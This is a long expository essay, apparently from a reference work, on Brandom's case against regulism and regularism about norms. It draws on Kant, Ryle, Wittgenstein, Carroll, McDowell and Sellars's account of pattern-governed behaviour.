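# Regulism, Regularism and Norms Implicit in Social Practice

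## What a norm is, and what it takes to be bound by one

A norm is a standard by which a performance counts as correct or incorrect. A chess move can be legal or illegal, a sum right or wrong, a handshake too long. Some norms, such as traffic laws, have an author and a text, but most have neither. English speakers say "big red ball" and hear "red big ball" as wrong, though few could state the rule for ordering adjectives that they are following. Regulism is the view that every norm is nonetheless an explicit rule or principle, so that whether a performance is correct always depends on a stated rule. Regularism is the view that an unwritten norm is just a regularity in what people do or are disposed to do.

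The names "regulism" and "regularism" come from the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who rejects both views in *Making It Explicit* (1994). The book tries to explain what words mean by how people use them, and to explain that use by the norms to which people hold one another. On his account, the most basic norms are implicit in practice. People show them in how they treat performances, before anyone states them as rules. Brandom therefore has to explain how people can be bound by norms that nobody has stated.

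Brandom was a student of Richard Rorty and a colleague of Wilfrid Sellars, and in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* (2018) he presents his work as joining their two strands of American philosophy. Heath, in *Brandom on the sources of normativity*, says that Brandom's 1994 book aims to replace representation as the central notion in the theory of language and knowledge with notions drawn from social action, above all that of a social norm. Even readers who take the project seriously dispute its foundations. Heath counts the first chapter, which lays the groundwork about norms, among the book's most unsatisfactory parts.

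### What people do, what they take to be correct, and what is correct

Four friends agree to split an $84 restaurant bill evenly. One of them does the division in her head and announces $20 each, and everyone nods. Three of them put down $20. The fourth puts down $15, though the whole table takes the correct share to be $20 and it is $21.

Any of the three figures could have been different while the other two stayed the same. If the fourth friend had emptied his pocket onto the table and the money had happened to come to $21, he would have paid the correct share while everyone thought he had overpaid. When the waiter points out that the money is short, the friends say that they got the share wrong, not that $20 was right until he spoke.

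Brandom distinguishes normative statuses from normative attitudes. A normative status is what someone is in fact committed to, entitled to or obliged to do, such as the fourth friend's owing $21. A normative attitude is taking or treating a performance or a person as having such a status, as when the friends take him to owe $20. Brandom's *Genealogy and Magnanimity* gives commitments, responsibilities and authority as examples of statuses, and describes attitudes as acknowledging or attributing them. Roughly, a person acknowledges her own debt and attributes one to somebody else.

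An attitude in this sense need not be put into words. Someone who looks at the $15 and waits is already treating the payment as short, and small children treat a playmate as having jumped the line well before they can explain what a line is for. Brandom's account depends on this. If treating something as incorrect always meant explicitly judging that it broke a rule, the stated rule would have to come first and no norm could be implicit in practice.

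In the restaurant case, an even split was the standard only because the four friends agreed to it (they could each have paid for what they ate). Yet once they had agreed, all four could be wrong about what they owed. Brandom holds that attitudes institute statuses in general, so he must explain how people can be wrong about something they created.

An act can be correct under a norm without being good, and most norms have nothing to do with morality. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant compares the precepts a physician follows to cure a patient with those a poisoner follows to kill one. He ranks them equally as precepts of skill, since each serves its purpose perfectly. A dose can be correct by the poisoner's standard whether or not anyone should apply that standard.

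### Making a claim as taking on a responsibility

In a paper on action, norms and practical reasoning, Brandom credits Kant with treating both judgment and action as the application of concepts, and with understanding concepts as rules that determine what knowers and agents have made themselves responsible for. On this view, making a judgment already involves taking responsibility for it. Brandom thinks Kant thereby overturned a familiar picture in which a belief is a sort of inner image of how things are, and norms apply only later, when somebody assesses the image for accuracy.

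In the 2018 lectures, Brandom explains the idea in terms of speech. To make a claim, he writes, is "committing oneself, exercising one's authority to make oneself responsible". Suppose a woman on a station platform tells a stranger, "The last train has gone." She has also committed herself to what follows from this, including that no train will get the stranger home tonight and that there is no point in waiting for one. She cannot add that the 11:40 is running late, because that is incompatible with her claim. The stranger may also ask how she knows. She is entitled to the claim if she has read the timetable, but not if she merely has a feeling about it. On Brandom's view, to understand her remark is to know what it commits her to, what would entitle her to it and what it rules out.

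A parrot on the same platform could produce the same sounds, but it would not be claiming anything, because it could not tell what follows from them or what would count against them. Brandom calls this ability to sort reasons rationality, and in *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice* he describes it as being able "to tell in practice what is a reason for what". Since the ability is practical, the woman must respond properly when the 11:40 pulls in, but she does not need a theory of inference.

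Action works in a similar way. We can ask a man running for a train why he is running, and his answer can be good or bad. If he wants to get to Boston and is running for the Albany train, he has made a mistake. If he had instead tripped and fallen down the station stairs, we could look for the cause of his fall, but he would have no reason to give for it.

In Brandom's reading of Kant, a person who makes a judgment must fit it together with her others, giving up whatever conflicts with it and accepting whatever follows. Graves, writing in the journal *Existenz*, argues that this "task-responsibility" alone cannot account for normativity in the strong sense, in which judgments answer to objects and moral obligations constrain actions. Graves is right that being answerable for one's commitments takes more than making them fit together. A man convinced that the railway has closed could adjust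 all his other beliefs to match while the trains went on running. To fill this gap, Graves would add elements of Christine Korsgaard's theory of practical identity, which traces a person's obligations to the self-conceptions under which she values her own life. Brandom relies chiefly on the other people who keep track of what a speaker has committed herself to.

### Two ways of being subject to a rule

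All of this draws on a contrast made by Kant, who writes that everything in nature works in accordance with laws, but only a rational being can act in accordance with the *representation* of laws. He calls this ability a will. A falling stone accords with the law of gravity without having any conception of it, whereas a woman who returns a borrowed book because she promised to acts on a conception of what her promise requires.

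The difference is clearest when something goes wrong. If a stone hung in mid-air, physicists would conclude that they had missed a force or had the law wrong. If the woman keeps the book, the norm about promises still holds and she is at fault. Kant divides the sciences on this basis. Physics deals with the laws according to which everything happens. Ethics deals with the laws according to which everything ought to happen, and also covers the conditions under which it often doesn't. He adds that "ought" has a use only where compliance is not guaranteed. A holy will, which by its own nature always willed the good, would be subject to the same objective laws as everyone else, but no imperatives would apply to it.

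So a norm must be something a person can violate. Kant also requires a connection between the norm and the action. He says that conduct that matches the moral law but isn't done for its sake matches it only by luck, and will sooner or later depart from it. The friend who empties $21 out of his pocket is a harmless example, because he pays the correct amount without the standard playing any part in what he does.

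The English speaker with her adjectives is unlike the stone, since she can slip, notice and correct herself. She is not much like the promise-keeper either, because she has no rule in view and might be surprised to learn that there is one. She does not act on the representation of a law if that means having a formula in mind, and any looser meaning needs to be explained. Brandom keeps Kant's idea that people are bound by norms through their grasp of them, but drops the assumption that this grasp must take the form of a stated rule. Kant himself gives this some support in the *Groundwork*, where he remarks that moral laws require "a power of judgment sharpened through experience" to distinguish the cases to which they apply. A person might know all the laws and still lack that judgment.

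### Knowing how and knowing that

The best-known account of this further ability comes from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in his address to the Aristotelian Society, *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945). Ryle argued against the doctrine that an activity counts as intelligent only because an inner act of considering propositions accompanies it. On that doctrine, a good cook first consults a truth about eggs and then applies it to the omelette. Ryle thought that knowing how to do something is neither the same as knowing that something is the case nor built up from such knowledge.

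Ryle asks what truths a clever chess player knows that would be news to a stupid one. Even if the clever player passes on every rule and tactical maxim he can think of, and his opponent memorizes them all, the opponent may still play badly. He is unlikely to remember the right maxim when he needs it, and even if he does, he may not see that it fits the position or know how to use it. He could also misapply any further maxims about when to use the first ones, so a regress threatens. Brandom turns this regress into an argument against regulism.

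A person can also do something well without having considered the principles behind it. Ryle describes a girl who cooks cleverly but has never considered any general truth about cooking. In his view, Izaak Walton could write down principles of angling, Mrs. Beeton principles of cookery and Aristotle principles of argument because people already fished, cooked and argued well. As he puts it, "Rules, like birds, must live before they can be stuffed." Written rules still help learners, and Ryle calls them "banisters for toddlers".

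Ryle allows that it is always possible in principle to state the reasons for a skilled person's actions. He also says that experts in disciplines such as mathematics and tactics cannot tell us what they know and can only show it. These remarks seem to conflict, but they are consistent if describing a skill is different from passing it on. An observer, or sometimes the expert herself, may be able to describe what the expert does. But giving advice takes abilities of its own (Ryle lists abstracting, expressing and impressing), which a fine cook may lack, and even a perfect description will not turn its reader into a cook. Ryle's examples support this limited claim, but not the stronger claim that some skills cannot be described at all.

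Philosophers still argue over whether knowing how and knowing that are two kinds of knowledge. Snowdon's *Knowing How and Knowing That*, a later presidential address with the same main title, questions the idea. Perhaps knowing how to make an omelette is knowing a fact about omelettes in an especially practical way. Brandom's case does not obviously depend on the answer. He needs people to be able to act correctly, and to tell correct from incorrect, without being able to state the standard, and the clever cook can do that however we classify her knowledge.

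Ryle's remarks about the word "implicit" are more awkward for Brandom. Ryle considers the suggestion that an untaught reasoner knows the logicians' formulas implicitly, or that an untheoretical chess player implicitly acknowledges a stock of maxims, and he dismisses it as a "shuffle". The suggestion puts the propositions back in the agent's head, unspoken, and a fool could have unspoken propositions too. The same complaint would apply to Brandom if "implicit in practice" meant an unspoken rule that everyone carries around, but he is talking about an ability. In the 2018 lectures, he calls telling in practice what follows from what "a kind of know-how", which people can later make explicit by stating what follows from what. On this usage, the norm is present in how people sort and respond to performances, and it need not already exist as an unspoken sentence.

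Ryle separates know-how of this sort from mere habit by distinguishing training from drill. A trainer can condition a circus seal to perform complicated tricks, and a sergeant can drill a recruit to slope arms, but neither performance requires intelligence. A recruit who is trained to shoot or to read a map also learns what mistakes are and how to avoid or correct them, and so "becomes a judge of his own performance". In Brandom's terms, he has acquired normative attitudes toward what he does, which the seal lacks. Ryle does not ask what makes the recruit's judgments of himself right. The recruit can misjudge his own map-reading just as the four friends misjudged the bill, and if nobody has written the standard down, it is not yet clear what he would be getting wrong.

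## Why norms can be neither all explicit rules nor mere regularities

An army could deal with the recruit's case by issuing a manual, so that he judges his map-reading correctly whenever his judgment agrees with the text. This is regulism, and the problem with it is that he can misread a manual as easily as he misreads a map. The army could instead declare that the standard is whatever soldiers regularly do with maps. This is regularism, and on this view it is hard to see how soldiers in general could ever be bad at reading maps. Brandom argues against both views in about a dozen pages near the start of *Making It Explicit*.

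### Rules for applying rules

In an invented office, a clerk works under a notice with the words "Stamp every completed form." He gets a form with the middle-name line blank because the applicant has no middle name, and the notice doesn't specify whether that form counts as complete. His supervisor pins up a second notice explaining that a form is complete once the applicant has filled in every line that applies to her. The next applicant has a middle name but never uses it, so it is unclear whether the line applies to her. A third notice could cover her case, and a fourth could address any doubts the third raised.

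Real offices rarely get past the second notice, since clerks soon catch on. Brandom's objection is that regulism has no room for catching on. The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that regulism is true, so that a performance is correct or incorrect only because of some stated rule.
2. A stated rule is a string of words. It settles a particular case only if there is a correct way to apply those words to that case.
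3. People can apply a rule wrongly, so applying a rule is itself a performance that can be correct or incorrect.
4. By step 1, some second stated rule must make one way of applying the first rule correct.
5. The second rule is also a string of words, and people can apply it wrongly too. It needs a third rule, the third needs a fourth, and so on.
6. The series never reaches a rule whose application is already settled, so none of the rules settles whether the clerk should stamp the form.

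Since the clerk plainly should stamp some forms, regulism must be false.

Some endless series are harmless. If it is true that snow is white, then it is true that it is true that snow is white, and so on forever, but the first truth does not depend on the later ones. In the regulist's series, each rule depends on the next, because without the second notice there is no fact about what the first one requires.

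Brandom takes the argument from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). One of Wittgenstein's examples is a table that pairs written signs with pictures. Most people would read it straight across, but someone could add a diagram of arrows to show that it should be read diagonally instead, from each sign to a picture on another row. Wittgenstein asks whether we could then imagine further rules to explain the arrows.

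Even a rule as plain as "add two" can be misapplied, though a regulist may deny it. Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to write out the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and has passed his teacher's tests on numbers up to 1000. When he continues past 1000, he writes 1004, 1008, 1012. He is sincerely puzzled when the teacher objects. Telling him to do the same thing at each step doesn't help, because he thinks he has. Wittgenstein compares this very odd pupil to a person who naturally responds to pointing by looking from the fingertip back toward the wrist. But the pupil heard the same words as the rest of us, so the words alone cannot be what makes our answers right.

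Kant also saw this difficulty. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he points out that if logic tried to give rules for telling which cases fall under a rule, people would again need judgment to apply those rules. This fits poorly with Brandom's portrayal of Kant as modeling all norms on explicit laws. In *Constructing Commitment*, Kiesselbach (2012) notes that Brandom concedes in a footnote that Kant gave this warning. Kiesselbach thinks the only criticism that seems to remain is that Kant made very little of the warning.

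### Sellars's metalanguages and Carroll's notebook

Sellars reaches a similar conclusion in *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954) by asking how a child could learn her first language. Suppose that learning a language is learning to obey its rules. A rule for using the word "red" has to mention the word "red", so it belongs to a metalanguage, a language for talking about another language. Obeying the rule means doing what it requires because it requires it, so the child must understand the rule and therefore already know the metalanguage. But she would have had to learn the metalanguage by obeying rules in a third language, and that one by obeying rules in a fourth, and so on without end, so she could never learn a first language.

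Adults can learn a second language from rules because they already have a first. An English speaker, for example, can study French from a grammar book written in English. Sellars's argument is about the first language, and it assumes that the learner has no other language in which to understand the rules. One could resist this assumption by following the American philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that children are born with an inner language, which they use to form hypotheses about the words they hear. Nobody has to learn an inborn language, so the regress of learning would stop there.

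This doesn't help the regulist much. If the child applies her inner rules, she can apply them wrongly, and the question about correct application comes back. If her brain simply runs them, as a player piano runs its roll, then what lies at the bottom is a mechanism and whatever it regularly does. That is a form of regularism. (Sellars's own way out is a kind of behavior that is neither accidental nor guided by a rule the speaker has in mind.)

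Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) describes a much older regress, about reasoning. The two characters discuss a short argument from Euclid. Its premises are (A) that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) that the two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. Its conclusion is (Z) that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts A and B, but not yet (C) that if A and B are true, Z must be true. It challenges Achilles to force it, logically, to accept Z.

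Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept C. The Tortoise agrees once Achilles has written C in his notebook, but then declines to accept Z. Achilles protests that Z follows from A, B and C. The Tortoise points out that this is another conditional, so they write it down as D. When Achilles warns that Logic will now "take you by the throat", the Tortoise replies that whatever Logic is good enough to tell it is worth writing down, and this becomes E. Months later the notebook is nearly full, and the Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps so far, with several million to go.

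Carroll doesn't state the moral of his story. Achilles treats the step from the premises to the conclusion as one more thing for the Tortoise to believe. The Tortoise accepts everything Achilles writes in the notebook but never draws the conclusion, and accepting further conditionals is no substitute for drawing it. Ryle discusses the story in his 1945 address and counts knowing a rule of inference as a case of knowing how.

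One could object that the Tortoise never really accepts C. If a man agrees that the match is off if it rains and that it is raining, but shrugs when asked whether the match is off, we would wonder whether he understands the word "if". This seems right, but it supports Brandom, because if properly accepting a conditional includes being prepared to draw conclusions from it, a practical ability is already part of understanding the sentence.

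### What the regress proves

These arguments support the fairly narrow conclusion that explicit rules are not the basic kind of norm. Whenever a stated rule settles what someone should do, some standard for applying rules correctly remains unstated. Nobody could have a stated rule without being able to tell right applications of it from wrong ones, but people can act correctly without stated rules, as Ryle's clever cook does.

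Rules can still be useful. The clerk learned from the second notice what to do about most blank lines. The notice helped because he could already read and sort forms well enough to use it.

It also doesn't follow that some particular norm can never be stated. Whenever a doubt arises about how to apply a notice, the supervisor can write another notice to deal with it. But she can't write them all, because each new notice raises a new question of how to apply it.

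The regress also leaves open what the unstated norms are. Step 3 relies on the fact that people can apply a rule wrongly, which implies that there is a correct way to apply it. But we might still hope to explain that correctness in simpler terms. Perhaps the clerk at some point just responds to forms as his training has led him to, and "correct" is our word for the usual response. Regularism is the general form of this proposal.

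### Fifty stamped forms

Now suppose the invented office never had any notices. The clerk has stamped 50 forms so far, all under 100 pages long. "Stamp every form" fits what he has done, but so does "Stamp every form under 100 pages and no others". Should he stamp form 51, which has 120 pages?

If he stamps it, he conforms to the first regularity and breaks the second. If he leaves it alone, he conforms to the second and breaks the first. A regularist wants to say that the correct thing to do is whatever continues the regularity in the clerk's work, but both options do that. Brandom's argument, applied to this case, has five steps:

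1. Suppose that regularism is true, so that a performance is correct if it conforms to the regularity in what people have done.
2. At any time, people have done only finitely many things.
3. Any finite set of performances fits many regularities, and these disagree about new cases.
4. Whatever the clerk does next will therefore conform to some regularity in his past work and break another. "Conforms to the regularity" means nothing definite until we single one out.
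5. His past work does not single one out, and if we choose one as the pattern he *ought* to continue, we have relied on a norm to explain what a norm is.

We can make any new performance count as regular by drawing the boundary of a regularity in a suitable place. Brandom calls this gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to get the result one wants.

The series 2, 4, 6, 8 can be continued with any number. The formula 2*n* gives these four terms, but so does 2*n* + *k*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4) for any *k*, because the added part is zero when *n* is 1, 2, 3 or 4. The fifth term is then 10 + 24*k*, which we can make any number by choosing *k*. For example, it is 34 if *k* is 1 and 13 if *k* is 1/8.

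A longer record doesn't remove the problem. If the clerk stamps form 51, we can rule out "Stamp every form under 100 pages", but "Stamp every form under 121 pages" still fits everything he has done. The next unusually long form will raise the same question.

We might ask him which rule he has been following, but he may never have thought about it. If he answers "I stamp every form", he has given us an explicit rule, and we need to know how to apply it. When a folder arrives containing a form and three appendices, does he stamp the folder, the form or all four documents? His answer can still be useful, as the supervisor's notices were, but it takes us back to the regress of rules.

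Kiesselbach traces our interest in the problem to a practical need: when someone does something unexpected, we have to decide whether he has failed at what we thought he was doing or has been doing something else all along. If the clerk leaves form 51 unstamped, his record fits both a failed attempt to stamp every form and a successful attempt to stamp only the short ones. Kiesselbach adds that, on Brandom's reading of Kant, if a person keeps rejecting our charge of error after careful discussion, and nothing else explains his behavior, we should usually suspect that we have misunderstood what he was doing.

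### Why dispositions do not settle it

Dispositional regularism improves on this account by identifying the norm with what people are disposed to do, not just what they have done. The clerk is disposed to respond in certain ways to forms he has not yet seen, so the view gives an answer about form 51. If he would stamp a 120-page form, then "Stamp every form under 100 pages" does not describe him correctly, even if no such form ever arrives.

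Brandom objects to the view that the correct performance is whatever a person is disposed to do. Nobody can violate their own dispositions, he argues, so on this view nobody could make a mistake. Suppose a clerk tends to miss a form when it is stuck to the one above. He is then disposed to miss stuck forms, so he is right to miss them. The same reasoning makes every habitual slip correct. The American philosopher Saul Kripke uses a similar point in his skeptical argument that no fact about a person settles what she means by her words.

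Brandom's claim is a little too strong, because people can fail to do what they are disposed to do. A glass in a well-packed box is still fragile, although it doesn't break when someone drops the box. Similarly, a clerk disposed to stamp every form may miss one because a colleague jogs his arm. But the regularist must now choose among dispositions, just as she previously had to choose among regularities. The clerk is disposed both to stamp forms and to miss stuck ones, and the regularist must explain why only the first disposition sets the standard.

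She could say that the correct performance is the one the clerk is disposed to give under good conditions, when he is rested, attentive and in no hurry. This deals with the stuck forms, but not with mistakes people make at their best. A man who has always believed that seven times eight is 54 will write 54 even under those conditions. We could add that conditions are not good unless the person gets the right answer, but then we would be using the idea of a right answer to explain what a right answer is.

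Nor is it enough to add more people. All four friends in the restaurant were disposed to say that the share was $20, and it was $21. (Regularities in how people reward and punish one another are a further proposal, with difficulties of their own.)

### Simple and natural regularities

Most readers will feel that "Stamp every form" is the real pattern in the clerk's work and that the version with 100 pages is contrived. Building on this feeling, a regularist can say that although nearly any behavior fits countless regularities, some are much simpler than others, and the norm is the simplest one that fits.

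Brandom answers that the regularist presupposes a norm. To single out one regularity from all those that fit people's behavior, she has to treat it as the one people ought to conform to, so she relies on the "ought" she was trying to explain.

Simplicity also seems to depend on vocabulary. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point about predictions in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), and it applies to the office too. Suppose the clerks call anything under 100 pages a "slip" and anything longer a "tome", and have no word for both. They will find "Stamp every slip" simple and "Stamp every slip and every tome" a little complicated. If simplicity depends on how people happen to talk, it can hardly settle which way of going on is correct.

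But the regularist doesn't need vocabulary to rank regularities. David Lewis argued in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) that some properties are more natural than others, whatever words people have for them. Being an electron is more natural than being either an electron or a cow, because electrons resemble one another in a way that electrons and cows do not. If Lewis is right, regularities have a ranking that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, and the regularist can say that the norm is the most natural regularity that fits what people do.

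Brandom's answer does not rule out this version. Astronomers can draw infinitely many curves through their observations of a planet, and they choose a simple one without thinking that the planet *ought* to follow it. The norms of good astronomy apply to the astronomers, not the planet. Likewise, a regularist who singles out one pattern in the clerk's work need not be telling him to continue it. She may be identifying the norm with that pattern, much as chemists identified water with H₂O. Kiesselbach, restating Brandom's argument, writes that a finite stretch of behavior fits infinitely many norms "no matter how simple" its regularity is. That is true, but a regularist who ranks those norms already accepts that there are many.

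Her proposal can still pick out the wrong norm. Suppose everyone in an office leaves dirty cups in the sink nearly every day, and everyone is annoyed when the others do it. The simplest and most natural regularity in what they do with cups is leaving them in the sink, but the norm is to wash them. The regularist could appeal to the annoyance instead. She would then be looking for norms where Brandom also looks, in how people respond to what others do. But she would still need to explain what makes their annoyance appropriate on some occasions and not on others.

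She also has to explain what is wrong with breaking a pattern. Suppose the clerk forgot to stamp form 17. A statistician might still say that "he stamps every form" best describes his work, because it is simple and fits 49 cases out of 50, and call form 17 an outlier. But an outlier need not be a mistake. If the clerk has hummed at his desk every day for a year and is silent today, today is an outlier too, and he has done nothing wrong. A ranking of patterns may pick out both the stamping and the humming, but it wouldn't explain why he should correct himself only about the form.

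The gerrymandering objection is therefore weaker on its own than Brandom makes it sound, since an objective ranking of patterns might answer it. The objection about error is harder to answer, because the most natural pattern in someone's behavior can be one they ought to break or are free to break.

### Between Scylla and Charybdis

Avoiding the problem with either view can make the other look attractive. Someone who wants to stop the regress of rules may say that people finally just respond as they do. But people can respond wrongly, which makes it tempting to bring back a rule that determines the right response. In *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule* (1984), John McDowell, Brandom's colleague at the University of Pittsburgh, described this as steering between Scylla and Charybdis, the monster and the whirlpool on either side of a strait in the *Odyssey*. Scylla is the idea that understanding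 is always interpretation, so that we must interpret every rule before we can follow it. We might avoid it by saying that calling something green can be like crying "Help!" when drowning, simply a reaction a person has learned. But this risks Charybdis, a picture on which there are no norms at the basic level.

Brandom takes up the image and draws two conditions from the arguments. First, an account of implicit norms must not make correctness depend at every stage on a stated rule or on somebody's interpretation of one. Second, it must distinguish what people do, or are disposed to do, from what it would be correct for them to do. So there can be a right way for the clerk to handle form 51 even if nobody has written it down, and he can get it wrong even if he does exactly what he was disposed to do.

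An account of norms can easily meet either condition alone. A detailed enough rulebook preserves the difference between what clerks do and what they should do, and their habits can be described without a rulebook. Brandom wants an account of social practice that meets both conditions. Whether his own account does so is disputed, and some critics argue that it faces the same dilemma.

He attributes these conditions to Wittgenstein's arguments, but admits that Wittgenstein would not have wanted a theory that met them. In *Making It Explicit* he calls Wittgenstein a "principled theoretical quietist", someone who thinks philosophy should clear up confusions and not build theories. Kiesselbach, who defends Brandom's project, likewise describes the remarks on rules as an exercise in minimalism. On his reading, they are meant only to remind us how we ordinarily use words like "correct".

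McDowell makes a more serious complaint in *How Not to Read Philosophical Investigations*, where he argues that Brandom misreads Wittgenstein's remarks about signposts and section 201 of the *Investigations*. McDowell thinks this misreading makes Brandom's account of what is implicit in practice look more Wittgensteinian than it is.

In section 201, Wittgenstein presents the paradox that a rule could not determine what anyone should do, because any action can be made to accord with it under some interpretation. Brandom reads this passage as an argument that explicit rules must rest on norms of another kind. But Wittgenstein goes on to say that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding, and that there is a way of grasping a rule which is *not* an interpretation. People show this grasp in what they call following the rule and going against it in actual cases. If we never needed an interpretation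 to get from the rule to the action, the regress does not begin, and we don't need a deeper layer of norms to connect the two.

Wittgenstein's signpost example supports this reading. He asks whether a signpost leaves us in doubt about which way to go, and answers that sometimes it does and sometimes it doesn't. A walker who has grown up with signposts sees the arrow and turns left. She can do this only because there is a custom of using signposts, but she does not consult the custom, or first see painted wood and then work out what it means. On McDowell's approach, we can mention the custom without having to explain in more basic terms how the signpost comes to point left.

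McDowell's reading of section 201 looks closer to the text, but it does not rescue regulism. A regulist thinks that every correct application of a rule depends on a further rule, and Wittgenstein denies this. McDowell and Brandom disagree about what to do once regulism is rejected. McDowell thinks that people who share a custom can simply see what a rule requires, and that the wish for a further explanation comes from the same misunderstanding as the paradox. Brandom thinks that we can still ask what a group of people must be doing to have a custom with right and wrong moves rather than just a habit. This seems a fair question even if Wittgenstein would not have asked it, but the arguments Brandom borrows from him may not oblige anybody to answer it.

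Brandt (2014), in an article also called *How Not to Read Philosophical Investigations*, argues that an "excessively anti-systematic" reading leads McDowell and Warren Goldfarb to neglect Wittgenstein's positive claims about understanding, above all his claim that it is a kind of ability. Brandt is criticizing their view of understanding, not McDowell's objections to Brandom, but if he is right, Wittgenstein does make a general claim about what understanding consists in. Brandom would still have to add something to that claim, since the pupil who writes 1004 after 1000 also has an ability to continue a series, and calling understanding an ability does not explain why his is the wrong one.

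## Sellars on behavior governed by a pattern but not by a rule

Sellars did not always think that a regress of rules was a serious problem. In *Language, Rules and Behavior* (1949), he granted that using rules is governed by further rules, but denied that this regress was vicious. He thought it would be vicious if a learner had to master endlessly many rules as different from each other as the rules of chess are from those of bridge. But the higher rules largely repeat the lower ones. For example, someone who can name a word by putting it in quotation marks can name that name by adding another pair. Sachs, in *A Cybernetic Theory of Persons*, reads this early essay as using Edward Tolman's behavioral psychology to put Kant's ideas on a scientific footing.

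A recipe for making new rules out of old ones helps with how much there is to learn, but a child who doesn't yet understand any rules can't use it to get started. Sellars saw a related difficulty in 1949. He wrote that the regress would still be vicious if an inner event expressing the rule had to bring about every instance of rule-governed behavior. So some of that behavior must come about in another way.

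By 1954, in *Some Reflections on Language Games*, Sellars takes the regress to refute the idea that learning a language is learning to obey its rules. But it is too weak to say that the child learns only to *conform* to them, which means doing what the rules require in the right circumstances, however she comes to do it. If a gust of wind slides a bishop along a diagonal, the bishop's movement conforms to the rules of chess, but nobody has made a move. Sellars sees a false dichotomy between behavior that merely happens to fit the rules and behavior by someone who has the rules in mind and intends to satisfy them.

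### The bee's dance

A honeybee that has found a good patch of clover returns to the hive and dances. It waggles forward in a straight line, circles back and repeats the run, whose angle and length guide other bees to the clover. Sellars asks what it could mean to say that the bee makes a particular wiggle *because* it is part of the dance. The bee doesn't picture the dance and set out to perform it, but its turns don't come in the right places by chance.

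Sellars answers with evolutionary history. The first bees to move in this pattern did not make each turn because of its place in the dance. Their "wiring diagram", his phrase for the inherited organization behind the behavior, just happened to produce the pattern. That wiring helped groups of bees survive, and heredity and natural selection spread it until all bees had it. So a bee today turns left at a certain point because of what that turn contributes to the dance. If such turns had not been part of a useful dance in the past, the bee would probably not have the wiring that produces this turn.

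The bee's wiring causes its movements, and actual dances by earlier bees affected which wiring survived. The explanation can therefore mention the whole dance without treating an abstract pattern as the cause of the individual movements.

Sellars then applies the idea to learning. He suggests that we could think of one animal as a series of short-lived animals, each inheriting its habits from the one before. New behaviors take the place of mutations, and the psychologists' "law of effect", that animals tend to repeat what has brought them rewards, takes the place of natural selection. Suppose a baby says "ball" to a ball, a spoon and the dog, and her parents are delighted only when she says it to the ball. Eventually, she says "ball" mainly to balls. She gets the word right because of her parents' reactions, not by accident, even though she has no rule in mind.

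Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, calls such behavior pattern-governed. It shows a pattern because selective reinforcement has strengthened the tendency to fit the pattern and extinguished the tendency to depart from it, not because of an intention to produce the pattern. *Sellars on Functionalism and Normativity* (Akagi, 2009) contrasts this with the constant acceleration of a falling body, which is perfectly regular even though no intentional, social or natural pressure has selected for it.

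Pattern-governed behavior differs from a mere regularity in how it came about. This improves on regularism, but a history of reinforcement is still not a norm. A clerk may hum at his desk every day because humming has always cheered him up. The law of effect has then selected his humming, but he makes no mistake on a day when he is silent.

### Entering language, moving within it and leaving it

Sellars thinks any language needs three types of pattern-governed behavior. In a *language-entry transition*, a speaker responds in words to something she perceives or to a state of her own. For example, she sees a ripe tomato and says "This is red." In an *intra-linguistic move*, she goes from saying one thing to saying another, as in Sellars's example "Lightning, so shortly thunder." In a *language-departure transition*, she goes from words to action, as when she says "I will now raise my hand"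 and raises it.

The patterns include things speakers avoid. A person who has learned the word "not" is not disposed to say in earnest, "It is raining and it is not raining." Sellars thinks these negative patterns matter far more than the positive ones, and that the rules behind them work mainly as constraints. He also means the transitions to cover thinking. In the 1974 paper, he treats a thought as something a person says out loud, or is briefly disposed to say, though he admits this is radically oversimplified.

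In Sellars's view, none of these transitions is an action, although actions can be built up from them. We can decide to look in the next room, but we can't decide to take there to be a burglar in it. Inference isn't an action either, which he illustrates with two men. Jones thinks, "All men are mortal, so no non-mortals are men." Smith thinks that if he is entitled to the first statement he is entitled to the second, notes that he is entitled to the first, and states them both. They produce the same two sentences in the same order, but only Jones infers one from the other, while Smith reasons about what he is entitled to say and then says it.

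Achilles kept giving Carroll's Tortoise the sort of sentence Smith thinks about, but the Tortoise needed Jones's ability. Sellars adds that this ability stays pattern-governed even after a person has learned to state the rule. Adults who have studied logic still don't infer by obeying its rules.

### Gauker's complaint about the missing moves

Gauker (2025), in *Sellars and Davidson on meaning-matching*, objects to Sellars that it is hard to say what the moves are for an ordinary word. We may infer "x is an animal" from "x is a dog", but we may also infer it from "x is a cat". Perhaps we may conclude that an animal is a dog if it is furry and friendly and it yelps and growls, but a friendly fox might yelp too. Entry transitions are also hard to specify. It is unclear whether there is a rule that anyone who looks at a dog in sunlight may say "That is a dog", even if the dog looks like a sheep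 and she only glimpses it. It is also unclear what a person must do after saying "This is a dog" when she is in the mood to pet one.

Sellars's emphasis on constraints doesn't help much here. A ban on calling one animal both a dog and a cat applies equally to both words, so it doesn't distinguish them. He could more plausibly say that we shouldn't expect speakers to list the rules, since they know the language as Ryle's cook knows cookery. But Sellars wants to explain meaning by these rules, so he should be able to produce at least a few that distinguish "dog" from "cat". The complaint is less damaging to the idea of pattern-governed behavior, because we can be confident that training explains a child's use of "dog" without being able to describe exactly what the training has taught her.

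Gauker also asks what the rules are for. He imagines speakers who sort animals correctly into dogs, horses and pigs, but whose rules allow them to infer only "How very nice!" from each classification. Their sorting would be useless. Gauker thinks we need to know how the rules as a whole help people cooperate. Sellars anticipated this objection in 1954, when he imagined a "pragmatist" who protests that languages help people find their way around the world and satisfy their needs. He replied that it is a category mistake to explain a sentence's meaning by its role in solving problems, and that the rules also cover talk about conduct.

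Gauker finds this unsatisfactory, and it is a thin account of what language does for us. Bees have their dance only because it led other bees to food, and the account leaves out this kind of usefulness. A practice can have norms without being useful. For example, members of a club can give its secret handshake wrongly even if the handshake has never been useful to anyone.

### How things ought to be and what people ought to do

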